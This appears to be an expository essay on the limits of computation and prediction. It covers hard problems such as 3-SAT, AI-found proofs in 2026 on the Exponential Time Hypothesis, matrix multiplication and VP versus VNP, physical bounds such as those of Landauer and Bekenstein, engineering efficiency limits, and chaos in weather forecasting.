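These bounds describe the hardest cases of each size, but the case someone needs to solve may be much easier. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units, and that researchers had proved by May 2004 that no tour could be shorter. The number of possible tours has almost 99,000 digits, yet the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

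The researchers could rule out huge groups of tours at once by exploiting structure in the map of Sweden. Programs for 3-SAT likewise solve chip-design formulas with more than a million switches. A shortcut for such cases need not work on every formula, so it doesn't contradict any worst-case bound.

The growth rate can also make a method look better than it is. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but even at *n* = 2 it needs about 10³⁰ steps.

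### A conjectured limit that was wrong

Finding a fast method is enough to show that one exists, but a proof that none exists must rule out every possible program, including those that work in ways nobody has thought of. In 2025 a journal published a supposed proof that the general version of 3-SAT, with rules of any length, requires nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected the proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

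Since proofs were scarce, researchers assumed that 3-SAT was hard and worked out what followed. The assumption they used most was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Decades of work have reduced the time for 3-SAT from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ, or about 2^(0.386n). Under the hypothesis, the number multiplying *n* in the exponent cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states this as the existence of a constant *c* > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring a factor polynomial in the formula's length. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm can be much faster than 2^(cn) and still not run in polynomial time.

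In October 2026 models at OpenAI and at Anthropic refuted it. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both reached their proofs on 16 October, and the companies announced them within hours of each other ten days later. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the new algorithms take

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

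steps, where the *O* hides a constant factor. They even count the settings that work instead of only finding out whether there is one. The fraction log log *n*/√(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which is what the hypothesis had ruled out.

The square root comes from how Anthropic's algorithm works, which Majdoddin (2026) describes in detail in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm turns the counting problem into one enormous sum over a network of *K* nodes, in which each pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It rewrites this sum as a combination of easier sums, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the merged network. Each extra round squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, which doubles log *K*, and divides the exponent of the running time, per bit, by √2. The exponent therefore falls in proportion to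 1/√(log *K*).

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. For a million switches it is still 0.97, using logarithms to base 2. If the hidden constant were 1, the new method would overtake the old 2^(0.386n) method at around 2⁵⁶⁰ switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The real constant is much worse. Majdoddin first puts the crossover at about 2 to the power 2.2 trillion switches, then improves the method and lowers it to 2 to the power 8.6 billion. He also proves that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern could be faster than the old methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. The last column of the table above therefore still shows the best anyone can do in practice.

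The news agency AFP interviewed three researchers who were organising a review of the proofs. Paturi's first reaction was surprise, but he expected the research built around the hypothesis to survive. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discoverer to be a human who could explain their thinking and whose hand he could shake. He expected AI to take over most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain, and had no idea what research would be like a year later.

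Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that about 50 of his own might be affected, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results survive in a slightly weaker form if one instead assumes a 1990 conjecture by Stearns and Harry Hunt. That conjecture in effect says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are not fast enough to refute it. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, the hypothesis implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as √*n*, while the 1990 conjecture implies that it must grow faster than *n*^(1/2−ε), however small ε is.

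Other supposed limits have also turned out to be wrong. In the *Cluster Editing* problem, the task is to add or remove at most *k* links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. The old hypothesis implied that no method could have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives such a method. However, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several hard problems for which nobody knows how to use the new algorithms, mostly ones whose solution has to be connected.

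The limit was in the people searching, not in the domain as many researchers had thought. Missing data had not been the obstacle, because the models had the same published mathematics to work from. The main evidence for the hypothesis had been that clever people kept failing to find a better algorithm. The 1990 conjecture rests on the same kind of evidence, and it now has to be judged against AI systems that search as well as people do.

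### Limits that AI proved

AI has also moved conjectures in the other direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, among the main results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. In a unique game, one colours the points of a network, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point forces the colours of all the points connected to it. The conjecture was that the problem becomes hard once a few links can fail. With enough colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell a network where some colouring satisfies 99% of the links from one where no colouring satisfies more than 1%, and the same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and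 0.

The proof matters mainly for problems where people settle for an approximate answer. In *Max-Cut*, one divides the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time method in 1995. It places the points on a sphere in many dimensions, with linked points as far apart as possible, and then cuts the sphere in half at random. The cut separates two points at an angle θ with probability θ/π. The placement on the sphere counts the same link as (1 − cos θ)/2, and the total of these values is at least as large as the best possible cut. The method therefore achieves, on average, at least

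$$\min_{0<\theta\le\pi} \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878$$

of the best cut. As *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) explains, researchers had proved only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. A method that guaranteed 0.9 might still have existed. The Unique Games Conjecture rules it out unless P equals NP, so 0.878 is the best guarantee that any polynomial-time method can give. For many other problems too, the standard approximation methods turn out to be the best possible. These limits all depend on P being different from NP, since if the two are equal, one can find the exact answers in polynomial time.

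On 23 November 2026 both companies published proofs of a limit that does not depend on P versus NP. The *determinant* of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and its *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only about 800 multiplications and divisions. Nobody had found anything comparable for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that nothing comparable exists. The proofs confirm his conjecture, which in technical terms is that the class *VP*, of formulas computable with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, is smaller than a class *VNP* that includes the permanent.

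Here the long human failure to find a shortcut did reflect a limit of the problem itself. But the result does not settle P versus NP, because it covers only methods that compute the permanent from the matrix entries by arithmetic. An ordinary program can also use the individual digits of a number to decide what to do next. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford says that the work may bring a solution of P versus NP closer, but that solving it will probably take new approaches. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) quotes a more hopeful Scott Aaronson, who feels for the first time that a proof that P differs from NP may not be far off.

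### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a good example of people and machines approaching a limit from above by finding faster methods. The *exponent* ω is the smallest number for which two *n* × *n* matrices can be multiplied in about *n*^ω operations, allowing for an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The school method shows that ω is at most 3, and it must be at least 2 because the answer has *n*² entries.

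In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so doubling the matrix size *n* multiplies the work by seven. The number of steps therefore grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd later lowered the exponent to 2.3755. Progress then almost stopped. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, points out that the best published bound before OpenAI's, 2.371177, improved on theirs only in the third decimal place. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound by a further 0.000018 in October.

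That same month, OpenAI's model lowered the exponent directly to 2.258 and then to 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) describes how the model started from identities for multiplying polynomials. The model's argument showed that fast methods exist without constructing one, and the paper supplies an explicit algorithm. If the hidden constant were 1, then at a billion steps a second, an exponent of 9/4 would cut the time to multiply two matrices with a million rows from 32 years to about nine hours. But *What the Machine Invented* (2026) finds that OpenAI's result gives no matrix size at which the new approach would be competitive.

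Many mathematicians had hoped to lower the exponent to 2, a goal that Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) calls "exponent two". On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which rules out 2. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method that uses only arithmetic on the entries needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The proof begins with circuits that check lists for repeated items. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, many such circuits could be compressed into a single circuit too small to do the job. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the version without division. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions a rival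 claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. The two results cannot both be right, and the checked proof is the stronger evidence. Kasanmascheff adds that Aaronson was less surprised by the number 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any bound above 2.

Now that we know both bounds, we can measure how much room for improvement people had left. They had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.371, which is 84% of the way to 9/4. Anyone who believed that the limit was 2 would have put the figure at 63% and overestimated how much further the exponent could fall. The exponent then fell by 0.12 in a month, so the near standstill after Coppersmith and Winograd did not mean that the limit was close.

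The November proof also contained a result that OpenAI had not announced. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. A circuit of ordinary logic gates needs at least about *n*(log *n*)^a gates, for some constant *a* > 0, to check whether a list contains a repeated item. All earlier bounds for general circuits and problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to *n*. Proving that P differs from NP by this route would take a far larger bound, one that grows faster than every polynomial, for some problem in NP.

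### What an answer to P versus NP would mean

If P equaled NP and someone found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, finding a solution would be about as easy as checking one. For example, the algorithm could determine whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols, which is a question in NP, and then work out the proof symbol by symbol. Kurt Gödel described this possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann and thought a machine could then largely replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. The halting problem would remain unsolvable, because it sets no limit on the length of a proof. The algorithm would not remove information limits either. It could find the best design according to a formula, but could not tell whether the formula describes the world correctly.

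If P equals NP, much of today's encryption would be in danger, because it depends on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. But Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily provide a usable shortcut, since the method might still be far too slow.

If P differs from NP, no reasoner has a fast method that solves every case of 3-SAT, and there will always be solutions that a reasoner could quickly recognise but not quickly find. That would be a limit of the domain, but it wouldn't show how near people are to it. Greater intelligence would still help, since a reasoner that spots more structure in particular problems could solve many cases that others can't, as the researchers did with the map of Sweden.

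Levin's work from 1973 suggests that cleverness would matter a great deal in either case. He described a program that runs every possible program at once, giving shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs. Whenever a 3-SAT formula has a solution, Levin's program finds it as fast as the best possible method would, apart from a constant factor. So if P equals NP, people already have a polynomial-time method for finding solutions. But the constant can be enormous. If the best method is a program 1,000 bits long, Levin's program spends only about one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on it, and someone who could work out which program to run would save nearly all of that time.

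## What do the laws of physics allow to be computed and built?

Supplying more time, energy or memory raises a resource limit. But the laws of physics cap how much computing a given amount of each can support, however ingenious the design. Physicists have worked out such bounds for computers, and engineers have older, similar ones for engines, wind turbines, solar cells and radio links. Some devices already come close to their bounds, while others fall short by many orders of magnitude.

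### The energy to erase a bit

Ordinary computers constantly discard information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 leaves open which of three possible inputs produced it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that discarding information has a minimum cost. Under the basic laws of motion, two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same later state. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was, the difference between the two possible pasts must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. At absolute temperature *T*, this releases heat of at least

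$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In a warm room, at 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times as much.

Some philosophers object that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics, the law that total entropy, or disorder, never falls. The IBM physicist Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, largely concedes this but still finds the principle useful for explaining things. The objection doesn't weaken the principle as a limit, because few laws of physics are as well tested as the second law.

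The principle applies only to steps that lose information, and Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid such steps by using gates that also run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores all three. A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results. The computer can clear them without erasing information by copying its answer into blank memory and then running the whole calculation in reverse. Bennett describes model machines whose energy use per step approaches zero as they run more slowly.

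Real machines also make errors, and Reilly and Lloyd point out that correcting them means erasing random bits, which takes at least Landauer's minimum energy for each bit. If a step goes wrong with probability ε, the machine must erase about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per step. With one error in a billion steps, that takes about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of Landauer's minimum per step. This amount is tiny but never zero, so an endless calculation would need an endless supply of energy.

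### Speed

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, derived a minimum time for a quantum system to move from one state to another that a measurement can tell apart from it with certainty. If the system's average energy is *E* above its lowest possible energy, that time is

$$\Delta t = \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E} = \frac{h}{4E}$$

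where *h* is Planck's constant and *ħ* is *h*/2π. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ such changes per second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT engineer Lloyd calculated how fast an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could compute. If all its mass became energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates would not change the total, because each gate would run proportionally slower.

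In the 1960s, Hans-Joachim Bremermann had derived a similar figure from the uncertainty relation between energy and time. *Bremermann's limit* is *c*²/*h*, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's number. According to *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, other researchers have largely disputed his derivation.

Lloyd's own figure also needs an extra assumption. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system that carries out any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Its clock is spread over many steps, so each state overlaps heavily with the next, and the number of operations per second for a given energy can grow without limit. But the clock needs one more quantum bit for every extra step. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also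 depends on how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel.

Nobody knows how to build anything like the imaginary laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at about 590 million degrees, and Lloyd calculates that even with only one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to shed heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. He also gives a lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, together they would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, this machine would give off more than a hundred times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, so even this lower speed would require almost fully reversible computing.

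### Memory

The number of bits that an object can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can be in. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper bound on this number for an object of total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*. Converted from entropy to bits, the bound that Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, gives is

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

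He argued for the bound by imagining the object dropped into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, while the black hole's entropy grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object held more information than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, which would violate the second law.

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated that light with the same energy in the same volume could carry only about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, a few thousand terabytes.

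Physicists argued for decades about what the bound means, because in quantum field theory even empty space has infinite entropy. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, avoided this problem by counting only the entropy and energy in excess of empty space, and showed that the bound then follows from a standard theorem. Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, proved a complementary result, that 2π*R* times the energy (in units where *ħ* and *c* are 1) limits how easily measurements inside the region can distinguish a state from empty space.

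Neither proof shows directly that the bound limits stored information. Hayden and Wang (2023) call that reading "folklore rather than established fact" in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, where they tested it on messages to a receiver who can reach only part of space. Ordinary bits and quantum bits stayed within the bound, but "zero-bits", a weaker resource that is enough to check whether a quantum state matches a given one, could exceed it. When Hayden and Wang also restricted the sender, zero-bits stayed within the bound too. People who write and read their records in the same region face both restrictions, so the bound probably does apply to a library.

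Adding energy raises Bekenstein's bound, but enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. The *holographic bound* allows for this and depends only on size. In bits, it is

$$I \le \frac{\pi c^3 R^2}{\hbar G \ln 2}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant. For a sphere the size of the Earth it comes to about 7 × 10⁸³ bits. There is still no complete quantum theory of gravity, and Bekenstein excludes violent settings such as the inside of a black hole. But if the bound is right, any civilisation in a bounded region can hold only finitely much knowledge, no matter how intelligent it is.

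A system with limited storage could still work out far more sums than it has room to write down, because the rules of addition take up very little space. But it would have to store most long strings of 0s and 1s almost in full, because no much shorter program can produce them. Chaitin studied this property, which is called high algorithmic complexity.

The physical limit on computing speed is far above what present machines reach. The table uses Reilly and Lloyd's rough figure of 10²¹ operations per second for all the computers in the world. That total is growing quickly, but even if it were a thousand times larger, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10¹⁶ times as many operations per second.

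| | Present machines | A kilogram of ordinary matter | Lloyd's one-kilogram limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10²¹ (all computers together) | 10⁴⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bits stored | 8 × 10¹² (a one-terabyte laptop) | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³¹ |

### The whole universe as a computer

The same reasoning gives a bound for everything we can see. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, took the average density of matter ρ, multiplied it by *c*² to get energy and by (*ct*)³ for the volume that light could have crossed in the age of the universe *t*, and applied the speed limit for the whole of that time:

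$$\text{operations} \approx \frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120}$$

The matter in that volume could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

Exponential growth quickly exceeds even this number. A computer that used the entire universe and had run since the Big Bang could have tried every setting of a 3-SAT problem with only about 400 switches. Quantum search, which needs roughly the square root of as many attempts, would raise this to about 800. The best method known before October 2026 would raise it to about 1,000 without quantum search. A million such universes would add only 20 switches to the original 400, so better algorithms help much more than extra hardware.

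The total amount of future computation is also finite if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as it does now. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and a civilisation can collect energy only from those it can still reach and return from. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine self-copying machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. These machines could deliver at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, below which nothing can cool without a constant supply of energy. Dividing the energy collected by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at that temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed in all future time. If computing power kept doubling at the historical pace of Moore's law, its growth would have to stop within 600 years.

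In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a mind could think forever on a finite store of energy by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled and hibernating in between. This plan fails because the universe cannot cool below the minimum temperature. Reversible computing does not obviously save it. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a mind with finite memory must eventually erase something to make room for new observations. A mind that never erased anything could perform only finitely many different computations before repeating itself. The exact figure assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration speeds up, the limit is much lower.

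### How close engineers have come

Bounds on particular technologies are more useful for judging headroom, because engineers can compare them with working devices.

| Technology | Physical bound | Among the best so far | Share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power station running between 1,600 °C and 20 °C | 84% of heat becomes work (Carnot) | 64% | 76% |
| Wind turbine | 59.3% of the wind's energy (Betz) | about 50% | about 84% |
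| Single-junction solar cell in ordinary sunlight | 33.7% of the light's energy (Shockley–Queisser) | 29.1% | 86% |
| Error-correcting code | minimum signal power (Shannon) | 0.9% above the minimum | 99% |
| Erasing a bit at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer) | about 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 0.003% |

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the best possible heat engine. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T_h* and releases waste heat at *T_c* can turn at most 1 − *T_c*/*T_h* of the heat into work. A better engine could drive an ideal one in reverse, as a refrigerator, and together they would move heat from cold to hot without any outside work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The bound rises with *T_h*, so a new alloy that survives hotter gas would raise it. But part of the gap in the table is unavoidable in practice, because burning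 gas cools as it gives up its heat, so it cannot deliver all of it at the top temperature.

A wind turbine cannot take all the energy from the wind. If it did, the air behind it would stop and block the air coming after. When the air leaves at a fraction *a* of its original speed, the share of energy captured is ½(1 + *a*)(1 − *a*²). This share is highest when *a* is one third, at 16/27, or 59.3%. Even a perfect design could therefore raise the share captured by the best turbines by less than a fifth, though there may be more to gain in cost, size and reliability.

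In a solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction, photons below a threshold energy pass through unabsorbed, and those above it lose their excess energy as heat. Lowering the threshold reduces the first loss but increases the second. William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency for such a cell in 1961, and later work with measured sunlight put it at 33.7%. The limit applies only to this design. In 2022 the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany announced an efficiency of 47.6% under concentrated sunlight for a cell with four stacked junctions, each tuned to a different part of the spectrum.

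People have come closest to a bound in coding. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel with bandwidth *B* and signal-to-noise ratio *S*/*N* has a capacity of

$$C = B\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per second. Below this rate, suitable codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and above it no code can. Shannon's proof did not supply practical codes, and it took engineers about fifty years to find some that nearly reach the limit. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed codes that in theory come within 0.0045 decibels of it. In simulations with blocks of ten million bits they came within 0.04 decibels, which corresponds to the 0.9% in the table. No intelligence, however great, could save more than that last 0.9% of signal power on this channel. It could still look for codes that are easier to decode, or that work better on short messages, where the achievable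 limit is lower.

Transistors, by contrast, could become tens of thousands of times more efficient before Landauer's bound mattered, and reversible machines could go further still. Living cells already work at much lower energies than transistors. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy of a strong chemical bond in a biological molecule at about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly 600 times less than a transistor operation. Bennett adds that some steps in copying DNA into RNA appear to be reversible in practice. Cells show that matter can process information reliably at these energies, but not that a general-purpose computer could be as efficient, because a cell can't run ordinary software.

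### Is everything that physics permits achievable?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. Suppose the laws permitted some physical change but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. Deutsch argues that this impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and that regularities have explanations. The explanation would itself be a law of nature, or follow from one, so the laws would forbid the change after all.

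The history of technology gives this view some support, because many tasks that looked hopeless needed only a different method. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, moving them one at a time. At one atom per second, assembling a kilogram of carbon would take more than 10¹⁸ years. Yet a growing tree takes a kilogram of carbon from the air and builds it into intricate structures, because its cells multiply and work simultaneously.

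But some arrangements that physics permits may take too many steps to reach. Suppose someone encrypts a long letter with a random key of 1,024 bits and burns every copy of the key. No law of physics forbids typing the right key, and anyone who knew it could read the letter. But if nothing works better than trying keys, even a quantum search would take about 10¹⁵⁴ steps, far more than the visible universe could have performed since the Big Bang. To say that the letter can be read "given the right knowledge" leaves out the difficulty of finding the key.

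Hossenfelder distinguishes what the laws of physics forbid from what is possible in theory but impossible in practice. She cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. But she notes that physicists have proposed other tests of quantum gravity based on different assumptions, so one hopeless method does not rule out testing it.

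A black hole could in principle work as a computer. The matter that forms it could encode a program, and the radiation it gives off could carry the answer. But Reilly and Lloyd calculate that a black hole has too little memory to absorb its errors unless they are extremely rare. By my rough conversion of their formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate about one error in 10¹⁵ operations. Decoding the radiation might also be too hard for any computer.

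Deutsch could answer that the finite size of the universe and the resources a search requires follow from physical law, so these tasks count as forbidden. That would preserve the claim but make it much less informative, because nobody could tell whether a technology is achievable just by checking that it breaks no known law. The claim would still be a good reply to people who call something impossible but can't say what prevents it.

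The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious. He defines *technological maturity* as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. The word "feasibly" excludes arrangements that nobody would have the resources to reach. Bostrom also conjectures that people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

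The conjecture is plausible where each step towards a technology is useful in itself, as it was with solar cells and codes, because someone then has a reason to pay for the next. It is less plausible where a project yields nothing until a vast investment is complete. Hossenfelder gives the example of a particle collider the size of the Milky Way, which would test quantum gravity. A smaller one might reveal nothing about it, and a civilisation could reasonably decide never to start. Greater intelligence might help find a cheaper route, but there may not be one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly cautions that even superintelligent AI would not be omnipotent.

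One field can also mature long before another. Error-correcting codes for some standard channels already need little more signal power than the theoretical minimum, but the computers that decode them still use tens of thousands of times more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum.

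## How much of the future can be predicted at all?

Even a computer with the greatest speed and memory that physics allows could predict no more than its information permitted. The irreducible error, which even the best predictor cannot remove, is easy to calculate in a game of chance. Suppose someone rolls two dice behind a screen and asks for a guess at the total, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The best guess is 7, and the average penalty is 5.83. A guesser who can see that one die shows a 5 should add 3.5, the average for the other die, and guess 8.5. This halves the average penalty to 2.92, and seeing both dice reduces it to zero.

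When someone guesses the total of two dice, the irreducible mean squared error is 5.83 if they have seen neither die, 2.92 if they have seen one and 0 if they have seen both. Greater intelligence cannot lower the error without more information. How much of the future anyone could predict therefore depends on how much information people could obtain and how quickly it goes out of date.

### Chaos

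In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is to start with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step multiply it by ten and drop whatever comes before the decimal point. The number 0.2718 becomes 0.718, then 0.18, then 0.8. If the starting number has more digits, someone who knows only the first four will know nothing about the result after four steps. To predict one step further, they must measure the starting number ten times as precisely.

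If errors double every τ days, a starting error ε reaches the size Δ at which a forecast becomes useless after

$$T = \tau \log_2\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

days. For today's weather forecasts, Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the doubling time at about one day. Halving the starting error therefore gains one day. Gaining ten days takes a starting error about a thousand times smaller, and gaining twenty takes one about a million times smaller. But better measurement would always help, so if errors always grew at this rate, no date would be too far away to forecast.

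### Lorenz's finite horizon

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz is famous for a 1963 model of chaos that behaves in this way. Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that some fluids are much less predictable. Within a fixed time, two slightly different states of such a fluid become as different as two states picked at random, no matter how small the initial difference is.

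The reason is that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives an idealised example. A computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that the model can forecast storms seven days ahead, and that this simplification is its only source of error. Forecasters then buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are in smaller features. If these errors grow twice as fast, the forecasters gain only half of seven days. Halving the boxes again gains a quarter of seven days, and so on. Even with infinitely small boxes, the range is only

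$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

Lorenz calculated that individual clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, weather systems such as storms a few days ahead, and the largest weather patterns a few weeks ahead.

Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow, and critics have questioned whether his conclusion follows from them. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues point out that mathematical results on two-dimensional flow count against a finite limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. But Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reports that three-dimensional flow does appear to have such a limit in models of turbulence. Clouds and small eddies are three-dimensional, so Lorenz may have been right about the atmosphere even if his derivation was flawed.

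In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that it could not, because friction between molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. Lorenz's argument against long-range forecasts still holds, since it requires only errors the size of a cloud.

When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a finite horizon of this kind. He linked the question to a famous open problem about whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved that problem by proving that a flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The proof does not by itself confirm Lorenz's hypothesis,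 because a flow breaking down is different from a small error spreading.

### Can weather forecasts reach past two weeks?

The traditional limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later experiments with physics-based models mostly gave similar or slightly longer limits. In Selz and Craig's simulations, reducing the starting error extended the forecast range at first, but the gains shrank once the error was below about a tenth of today's, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

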